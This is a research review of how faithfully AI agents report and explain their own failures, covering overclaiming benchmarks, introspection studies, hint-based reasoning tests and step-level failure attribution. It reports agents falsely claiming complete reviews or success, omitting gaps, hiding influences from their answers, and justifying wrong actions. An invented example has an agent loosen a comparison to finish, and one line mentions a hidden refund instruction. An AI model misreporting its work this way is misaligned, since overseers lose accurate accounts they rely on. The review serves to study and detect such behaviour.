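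On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The baseline found 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the baseline.

In one report the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had never checked whether the file existed. The command normally creates that file, and the human annotators had accepted the claim.

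These results are much more encouraging than those from earlier attempts to use models as judges, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The same team wrote the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may miss the same problems. Such a detector could be useful as a first check on incident reports, because it can flag a diagnosis that goes beyond the evidence. Someone can then investigate or run an experiment to look for the actual cause.

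### Work the agent did not do

Checking each claim in a report can miss a serious problem, because an agent can also mislead its reader by leaving something out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested this with five long review tasks of at least 100 files each, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked agents to state how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to claim success.

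The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had entered the agent's context. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%.

The balance between false claims and silence varied greatly between models. When its review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage 9.8% of the time, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but it did not mention the gap at all 65.9% of the time. A check for false statements alone would have ranked it as the most honest model. Claude Opus 5 was the most likely to disclose a gap, doing so in 41% of its incomplete runs.

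Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed complete coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review still had to be finished.

When agents were told to use subagents, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, compared with 342 of 600 when subagents were forbidden. The number of misleading reports also fell, from about 276 to about 183, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The share may have risen because the main agent knew about its subagents' work only second-hand.

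Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% figure should not be taken as a general rate. The result matters for incident reports because "nothing else was affected" is also a claim about coverage, and an agent can make it in good faith after checking one folder out of twenty.

### Reporting a failure in plain view

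An agent in those reviews had to notice something it had not done. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier case, in which the model is shown the failure. Each of its 100 artificial tasks consisted of a user's request and the output of a tool call that had failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test run crashed. The model then had to reply to the user.

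Six models answered under three reporting policies, for a total of 3,600 responses. The baseline policy asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model not to claim access, checks or completion that the evidence didn't support. The third was an "evidence contract", which required an answer with four fields. For a crashed test run, a reply in this format might look like this (the example is invented):

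| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| STATUS | The tests did not run |
| EVIDENCE | The test program exited with an error before starting the first test |
| LIMITATION | It is not known whether the change works |
| NEXT ACTION | Install the missing package and run the tests again |

Models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses under the baseline, 9.3% with the added instruction and 0.8% with the contract. The reduction did not come from refusing to help, since annotators rated 98.8% of responses under the contract as useful, compared with 74.9% under the baseline. The added instruction worked much better for some models than for others. It cut false claims of success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3. With the contract, no model falsely claimed success in more than 2.0% of responses.

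The baseline errors were concentrated in tasks where the user pressed for an answer. Among the first three models tested, the false success rate reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. It was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or hinted at an expected answer. The tasks differed in content as well as wording, so the comparison doesn't prove that the pressure caused the errors. Still, an investigator who asks an agent to choose between two causes would do well to let it answer that it doesn't know.

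The contract is easy to try, but every task in the study involved a failed tool, so the results don't show whether it would also make agents deny real successes. The contract changed the wording, rules and format all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The annotators could often recognise a contract response from its layout, and Zhu and colleagues report no second, independent set of ratings.

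The tasks were also short, and most had a single step. In each task, a tool failed, whereas an agent writing an incident report often has to describe its own mistake, perhaps hours after making it. None of the contract's four fields is for recording a cause.

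## How well a model can explain its own error

When a developer asks an agent why it deleted the wrong folder, the agent will nearly always give a reason. In the invented case of the deleted `outputs` folder, that reason could come from four sources:

- The model's earlier computation. If some trace of it survives, the model could report what led to the deletion.
- A fresh reading of the transcript. The model could notice the outdated README line eight steps earlier and infer that it mattered, as any outsider could.
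- General knowledge of how such errors arise. People often mix up similar names, so the model could offer that explanation without checking anything.
- Cues in the question. "Did you confuse the two folders?" already contains a cause to agree with.

A model's report counts as introspection only if it draws on the model's earlier computation. The model can still get the correct answer by rereading the transcript, and a developer may then not care how it did so. The difference matters when the transcript fits more than one cause, as it does here, because introspection could then supply evidence that an outside reader lacks.

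*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own output is not evidence of how it produced that output. When asked for an explanation, the model simply runs again and produces text that looks like a justification. This argument assumes that nothing carries over from the earlier computation. In current models something can, because a model generating a new word draws on the internal states it computed for earlier text as well as on the text itself. Introspection within a session is therefore possible in principle, but only experiments can show whether it happens. If the harness has compacted the session, the internal states for the removed text are lost too.

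### People misreport their reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. Nearly everyone denied that position had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

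Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, rather than by remembering how they chose. In another of their experiments, which supports this more directly, students read an extract from a novel, and some copies left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported about themselves.

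On this view, people can also be right by accident, when the plausible cause is the real one. In an older experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier gave people a puzzle that they could solve by swinging a cord. He casually set a cord in motion as a hint, and slightly less than a third later said this had helped. Some people also saw a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited the useless one.

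Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats their dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised the subject had become. The comparison with an outsider is the useful part for research on models. If another model can explain the behaviour equally well from the same text, the explanation isn't evidence of introspection.

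### Planting a cause

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, so they often introduce a known one. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a version that rules out some other explanations. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and the hint always suggests a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to land on the hinted answer by chance. The score is

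$$\frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint and acknowledged its influence}}{\text{answers that switched to the hint}}$$

If a hint changes 50 answers and the model acknowledges its influence in 20 of them, the score is 0.4.

Work on this problem goes back to two papers from 2023, both summarised in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026). Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, could sound plausible but leave out a change to the prompt that had affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues measured how much the answer depended on the written reasoning.

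Results in the second tradition can be hard to interpret. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent running on GPT-4o and let it continue. Across 30 traces, the final answer stayed essentially the same about 77% of the time. Khanzadeh takes this to mean that the reasoning had little effect on the answer. But the agent often noticed the planted contradiction and corrected it later, as a model that was using its reasoning should.

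Newer hint tests are more relevant to agents, which get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema and Rajani, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues from sources such as emails and Slack messages. All the models acknowledged cues more often when the cues appeared in the user's message than when a tool returned them. The outdated README line would have reached the model as a tool result. If the same gap applies to incident reports, an agent may be less likely to name a cause that came from a tool, which is the kind an investigator most needs to know about.

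Training can make a model more likely to acknowledge a hint without making its reasoning more honest in other respects. In a case study in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a model mentioned the planted hint more often with each stage of training. During one stage, however, it also used its reasoning to construct a justification for the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

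Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because researchers have nothing to score when a model ignores the hint. And a model might acknowledge an obvious planted hint but miss an ordinary cause of an error, such as a misleading name.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes of the ordinary kind. One model, Gemma-3-27B, had to explain a script containing this function:

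`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only one run. The original names suggest a range, and the model seems to have relied on them instead of working through the arithmetic. If it had blamed an arithmetic slip, that explanation would have been reasonable but would have missed the cause.

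### Explanations that help people predict

The strongest support for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026), which tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. For instance, if a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, an observer should expect a different age to change the diagnosis.

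They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalised simulatability gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

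If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the explanations remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5% over 7,000 pairs of cases. But some were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. This happened about 7% of the time for frontier models and up to 15% for small ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

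These results are good evidence that self-explanations carry information, but they don't show that the explanations come from introspection. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the gain.

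They attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge, information about a model that outsiders lack. Consistent habits could also explain it. A model that generally weighs chest pain heavily will tend to mention chest pain in its explanation and rely on it again in the next case, even if the model has no access to how it reached the first answer.

A one-off failure also differs from these conditions more than the headline result suggests. The models judged short, tidy profiles, and the predictors needed only the models' general criteria. An incident report has to identify what led to one action in a long session, and the model might not repeat that action.

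### Looking for privileged access

Karvonen and colleagues tested privileged access in another way. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same data about the other. A model with useful inside information should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but neither did.

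They also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on its own behaviour. It improved substantially, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a different model that had read the same transcripts. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

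Other apparent cases of introspection have turned out to be explainable without it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model can write a sentence and then correctly report its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But a different model can infer the temperature equally well from the same sentence.

The best evidence that models can report on their own internal states comes from experiments that change those states directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capitals, while a model processed an unrelated request. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model named the concept in some trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text fixed, changes the hidden states at different positions,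 and tests whether the model can report where the change occurred. The model's reports tracked the changes, which it couldn't have inferred from the text.

Some models have limited access to some of their internal states, but this falls far short of knowing why they acted. Explaining a deletion means picking out one influence among many that all looked normal at the time, which is harder than noticing a concept that a researcher has inserted, because the inserted concept stands out. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level internal signals, and its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without such training.

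### Self-criticism and plausible excuses

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested how models explain themselves after they learn the right answer. Six models tried to match three short handwritten exam answers to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led to its choices.

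DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. It used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. When it saw the answers without context, it was also the least accurate model, at 23%, and the most confident, at 88%.

The difference between the models may partly reflect how often each was wrong. Claude Fable 5, which was right 94% of the time, often had nothing to explain. But error rates can't account for all of the difference, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek and mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. The study also used just three texts, and Lee did not test whether the explanations were true. DeepSeek's may well have been, since the models' errors do look like stereotyping. But a model could reach that diagnosis from general knowledge once it had seen the answers, so a perceptive explanation is not evidence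 that the model's judgement is reliable.

Cues in a question can lead a model to justify an action when it should have identified a mistake. Raval and colleagues asked three older models to explain the actions of a separate program that adjusted electricity generation. In 20 cases per model, the program had moved generation in the wrong direction when a better option was available. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19.

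The prompt asked why the program had chosen the action and presented the action as deliberate, which encouraged the program to justify it. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the obvious comparison, a neutral question about whether the action made sense. Their result is therefore better evidence about leading questions than about models. It is still relevant to anyone who asks an agent "Why did you decide to delete that?", because the agent may have deleted it without deciding to.

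A plausible explanation such as "I misread the output" is worth checking against base rates. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave models 19,663 situations in which an agent had to choose its next action. They separately asked the models factual questions about each situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action in about 12% of situations, and in 85.2% of those it had answered every factual question correctly.

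GPT-6.1 didn't misread facts very often, but when it got one wrong, it chose wrongly about 30% of the time, compared with 10.5% when it got them all right. The questions did not cover every relevant fact, and answering them correctly in isolation doesn't prove that the model used those facts when choosing. An investigator can still use this method by rerunning the model from the moment before the error. If the model consistently reads the output correctly in the new runs, "I misread it" becomes a less likely explanation.

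### The same mistake under another name

An agent has to recognise an error before it can explain it, and whether it does may depend on where the error appears. A harness labels each part of a prompt by its source, so the model can distinguish its own reasoning from a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these labels affect what the model will correct.

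The researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it. Then they asked the model to check its reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim, character for character, under a different label. A separate model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives results for 30 arithmetic tasks per model.

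| Where the false claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Also in a tool result | 43.3% | 3.3% | 90.0% |
| Also in a stored memory | 70.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

At least one new label produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 model-task combinations, and the largest increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

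Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised corrections by only 6.7 points, so the attention that repetition draws to the claim does not fully explain the effect. Putting the claim in brackets or a neutral wrapper helped more, raising Qwen's correction rate to between 33% and 40%, compared with 70% with the memory label. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to identify the claim.

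The models often worked out the correct final answer anyway, without mentioning the false step. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but did not treat their own reasoning as open to dispute. The equivalent in an incident report would be an agent that fixes its work without saying so and leaves an earlier false statement uncorrected.

The effect may be smaller in current models. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers had written the errors. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, identified every false claim under every label. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, told models that a proposed answer was either their own or another model's. Across 40 model versions, the "own" label raised ratings by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. But in the matched comparison of corrections, all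 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under either label. That test changed only a sentence about who had written the answer, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result.

An investigator could still copy a doubtful claim from an agent's report, present it to the agent as a tool result or a user's statement, and ask the agent to check it. This takes little effort, though nobody seems to have tested it on real incident reports. The wording of the request matters. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the share of false claims it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%. Systems that store an agent's reflections as facts may carry a similar risk.

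### Not knowing and not telling

A model's false causal account may be confabulation, where the model is confident and unaware that the account is false, or concealment, where it has the real cause available and withholds it. Better access to the log might help with confabulation but would do little about concealment.

In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn think people fail to know themselves more often because they can't access their mental processes than because they try to block out unwanted thoughts. That is a reason to take confabulation seriously, but training rewards models for certain kinds of answer, so the relative frequency of these two causes could be different in models.

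A model's written reasoning provides some evidence of what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open-weight model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the answer a user would see. It appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%.

In the 55.4% of cases, the model had certainly registered the hint, but leaving it out of the answer may not have been concealment. The count depends on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without recognising that it changed the answer. Nisbett and Wilson found that people, too, can remember something without recognising that it influenced them. Students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nearly all of them could recall the word pairs, but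 they almost never gave them as a reason.

The 11.8% is also hard to interpret. The model may have been unable to tell that the hint influenced it, or it may have left the hint out of both its reasoning and its answer.

Evidence of concealment would be stronger if a model attributed its answer to the hint in its reasoning, then gave a different reason in its response. Researchers could also vary the model's incentive to hide the cause and see whether its account changes. Gema and Rajani did something similar by telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning. The effect varied by model, and the warning did not reliably make models disclose cues from tools as readily as cues from users. This result is inconclusive, since a model with no access to the cause would have nothing more to disclose.

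A fluent apology doesn't show whether a model has found the cause of its error, guessed at it or left it out. Models learn from human writing what contrition sounds like and can produce it in all three cases. In Lee's study, DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations (95%) by thanking the user, so the thanks can't distinguish true explanations from false ones. Claude's confession of carelessness to William Baude likewise doesn't show whether Claude had found the cause of its error.

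## Finding and testing the cause of a failure

When an agent blames a lost folder on two similar names, its explanation is a hypothesis that an investigator can test without trusting the agent. To do so, the investigator needs a precise definition of what would count as the cause. Researchers who study failed runs usually look for the decisive error.

### A ten-step failure

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define the decisive error through a re-run. Someone keeps everything before step $t$ of a failed run, replaces the action at step $t$ with a correct one, and lets the agent continue. If $\tilde{\tau}_t$ is the resulting run and $Z$ is a check that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the decisive error is the earliest step whose replacement leads to success:

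$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tilde{\tau}_t) = 1\}$$

Suppose an agent has to calculate monthly sales totals from a file that writes dates with the day first, so that 03/04/2026 means 3 April. The last column of the table gives the agent's chance of success if it continued from that point many times. (The run and its numbers are invented.)

| Step | What the agent did | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
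| Start | | 80% |
| 1 | Read the request | 80% |
| 2 | Listed the project's files | 80% |
| 3 | Opened the first few sales and noted that dates put the month first | 30% |
| 4 | Wrote a script that skips any date it can't read | 20% |
| 5 | Ran the script, which stopped because a package was missing | 20% |
| 6 | Installed the package | 20% |
| 7 | Ran the script again and got monthly totals | 20% |
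| 8 | Wrote the report | 20% |
| 9 | Compared the totals with the company's ledger, and they didn't match | 20% |
| 10 | Blamed rounding, loosened the comparison and finished | 0% |

At step 3, the agent should have read further down the file, where a date such as 25/04/2026 would have shown that the day came first. Investigating the mismatch at step 10 could also have saved the run, but the error at step 3 is the decisive one because it came earlier.

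Under this definition, a step can count as the cause of a failure even if it was not a mistake. The agent did nothing wrong by listing the files in step 2, but it would probably have succeeded if it had opened a guide to the file's format instead. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting the definition to steps that were themselves wrong, but someone then has to judge which steps those were.

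A single re-run can also succeed or fail by luck, because an agent's choices vary. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, therefore work with probabilities. They write $V(h_t)$ for the agent's chance of success when it continues from the history $h_t$ with its remaining budget of steps, which is the last column of the table. The loss at step $t$ is

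$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

The agent loses 50 of its 80 percentage points at step 3, or 62.5% of the total loss. It loses another 10 at step 4, because skipping unreadable dates hid the evidence that the format was wrong, and the last 20 at step 10. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the "decisive step". That is also step 3 here, but the two definitions can identify different steps when a small early mistake precedes a large late one.

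### Why late errors attract the blame

Someone skimming this log would notice step 9, where the totals don't match, or step 10, where the agent explained the mismatch away, but could miss step 3 because it looks like ordinary reading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the term "downstream contamination" for this problem. Later steps inherit the earlier mistake and can show stronger signs of failure, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick a consequence instead of the cause.

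*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

An agent writing an incident report sees the same transcript and knows how the run ended, which can lead to hindsight bias. In the sales example, it might write, "I should have investigated the mismatch instead of loosening the comparison." That would be true, and a rule based on it might help, but the developer would still not learn that the agent had misread the dates.

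### Scoring a model that reads the log

Most research on this problem gives a model the log of a failed run and asks which step caused the failure. Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025) established this format. It contains 184 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents, and human annotators labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. According to Shah, the best early method identified the exact step in about 14% of cases.

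The strictest score counts only exact matches. Others allow the answer to be one or three steps away, and some runs have several accepted answers. If $\hat{t}$ is the model's answer and $T$ is the set of accepted steps, an answer is correct within $k$ steps when

$$\min_{t \in T} |\hat{t} - t| \leq k$$

In the sales example, a model that answered "step 4" would fail the exact test but pass with a tolerance of one. A tolerance of three is very generous for a run this short, since a random guess would pass six times out of ten.

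Some of the early difficulty came from how researchers posed the question. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. On the longer, hand-built part of Who&When, with the correct task answers supplied, these changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several commercial models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best exact-step score on the short, automatically generated runs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the hand-built ones, at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8% and 35.7% respectively. The hand-built scores differ by multiples of about 3.6 points, which implies only 28 runs, so the two Claude models differ by just one run on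 that set.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) instead replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects one failure, so each label records where the error was injected. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs, including some with images and video. Deng and colleagues tested methods on 300 of its text runs and on the original Who&When. The table shows results with one model, GLM-5.2. Their own method, DeFA, maps how later steps use information from earlier ones before it chooses which step to blame for the failure.

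| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three | Pro subset, exact step | Pro subset, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

With the same simple prompt, exact accuracy is almost four times as high on the Pro subset. Cleaner labels may explain part of the difference. Injected errors may also be easier to spot than errors that arise from an agent's own reasoning, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

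Finding the step is also easier than identifying the kind of mistake. On the Pro subset, DeFA chose the right category of error in only 41.0% of runs with GLM-5.2, and the single prompt did so in 28.0%. A causal account needs both the step and the kind of mistake. If an agent writes only "Something went wrong when I opened the sales file", a developer knows where to look but can't draw a lesson from it.

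### Information that a model has and doesn't use

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether models do badly because they lack the relevant information or because they leave it out of their answers. They used seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activations for every step in a log, then used them to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the step that annotators had blamed. On new logs, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

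The probes did far better than the models' written answers. For Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting methods found the exact step in 14.3% of the short runs, which was hardly better than guessing because those runs have nine steps on average. The probe found it in 47.6%. On the hand-built runs, the figures were 7.1% for prompting and 28.6% for the probe.

The study calls this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the experiment can't show that the model knows what went wrong. Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labelled examples. It might also have picked up regularities in the benchmark, such as where in a run the blamed step usually falls, without the model having understood the failure.

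A further experiment gives better evidence that the model itself can use the information. Zheng and colleagues found that some attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, tended to focus on the blamed step. When they passed that signal to the heads that produce the answer, Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs rose to 30.2%, about double its best score from prompting.

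The models in this study read other agents' logs, so the gap is not evidence that an agent conceals the cause of its own failure. The results also don't show whether the gap exists in frontier models, which already score about 50% on the short runs when simply asked.

### Disagreement about the right answer

There may be no single correct answer to which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark that accepts several causes for the same failure. Three expert annotators independently reviewed 289 logs. They marked every step they considered responsible, explained why and wrote what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the responsible steps in up to about 60% of cases.

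Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first and blame the step where it began writing code, while another might consider the code a reasonable start and blame a later bug. In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who blamed them. They also found that models sampled several times produced diagnoses and reasons that closely matched the experts', and concluded that earlier benchmarks had made models look worse than they were.

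That is probably partly right, but a model with several attempts and several acceptable answers also has more ways to succeed. Agreement between experts is also limited evidence, because all three could blame the same suspicious step even if the run would have failed without that step.

Labels in other datasets are also uncertain. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) began with 110 failed coding runs and kept 86, because in the other 24 no two of the three annotators chose the same critical step. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the official label uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's accuracy was 53% on the cases with clear labels and 7% on the uncertain ones, so many of its apparent errors may be due to the labels.

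Models also often disagree with each other about which event was decisive in a failure. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), four models read 20 failed runs of a financial research agent. Any two of them chose exactly the same event in only 9 to 12 runs.

Agreement is much better on broader questions, such as whether the agent or the task itself was at fault. On this question, *Verifying the Verifiers* found almost complete agreement among human annotators of software tasks, with a kappa of 0.929. The best automated reader, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, reached 0.833. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failure to the task, so an agent's report that a test was broken may reflect the same bias.

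### The failed agent is usually absent

In nearly all of these tests, a model looks for the error in a log it didn't produce. In practice, the agent that failed writes the incident report, often in the same session. High scores on *Who&When Pro* therefore don't show that agents can diagnose their own failures.

The failed agent could have an advantage over an outsider because of traces of its earlier computation, but a reluctance to dispute its own reasoning could cancel that advantage. To compare the two directly, researchers could ask the failed agent and an outside model to name the cause from the same transcript, then check both answers by re-running the task. None of the benchmarks above does this.

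### Running the experiment

A counterfactual re-run tests whether an error was decisive by correcting it and running the agent again from that point. In the sales example, suppose the agent blames its assumption about the dates in its incident report. The investigator makes two sets of copies of the project and the conversation as they were just after step 3, and changes the agent's note from "month first" to "day first" in only one set. The agent then continues 20 times from each version with the same step limit, and the investigator compares every result with the ledger.

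Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 of 20 unchanged runs and 15 of 20 corrected ones. The difference is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{15}{20} - \frac{6}{20} = 0.45$$

and its approximate standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{20}} \approx 0.14$$

The 95% interval is roughly 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or from 17 to 73 percentage points. The assumption very probably mattered, but the investigator can't say whether correcting it helps a little or a lot. With five runs in each set, 2 successes against 4 would look almost as impressive, yet the interval would stretch from about −15 to 95 points. (The approximation is poor for so few runs, which is another reason to do more.)

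Without the unchanged runs, 15 successes out of 20 might only mean that the original failure was bad luck. The unchanged runs also have to start from the same point as the changed ones. If the investigator restarted them from the beginning, the agent would often read the dates correctly on the second try, and the investigator would learn much less about the effect of the wrong note.

The result supports the claim that the assumption contributed to the failure, but not any claim about why the agent made that assumption. If the agent also reports that the first few rows misled it, the investigator needs another experiment to test that. This experiment would start before step 3 and use the same file, except with 25/04/2026 in the first row.

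### What re-runs say about labels

Shen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a large scale. They took 47 attempts in which an agent running Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, had failed to fix real software bugs. They restarted the agent from many points in each attempt, producing 15,576 continuations, and used each task's own tests to decide whether each continuation had succeeded. They also had four OpenAI models read the logs and name the first mistake.

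At 66% of the steps that the models blamed for a failure, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at all. Of 162 blamed steps, 67 came before the main drop in that chance and 88 came after it, including 43 from a point where the agent already had almost no chance left. The two GPT-6 models tended to pick steps that were too early, while the older GPT-5.5 and o3 tended to pick steps that were too late.

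The decisive step was usually unremarkable. In one attempt on the plotting library matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before that step and in none of 32 from after it. Agents have often held a wrong idea for a while before it appears in the code. File edits made up only 6% of the decisive steps but 31% of the steps that models blamed.

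The readers also named mistakes in successful runs, where there was no failure to explain. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in 8 of 10 such runs, while a human annotator did so in only 1 of 10. However, half of the annotator's labels that Shen and colleagues tested still showed no drop.

Shen and colleagues' experiment suggests that the models rarely identified a step that greatly lowered the agent's chance of success. Of the 95 distinct blamed steps that were tested, only 4 lowered it by 20 percentage points or more. Smaller drops are easy to miss, since the experiment used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a blamed step. There is weaker evidence on how often the models found the decisive step. Only 7 of their 188 answers named it, but the experiment doesn't locate that step precisely either. When Shen and colleagues repeated their procedure on data simulated from their own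 results, it recovered the correct step just 28% of the time.

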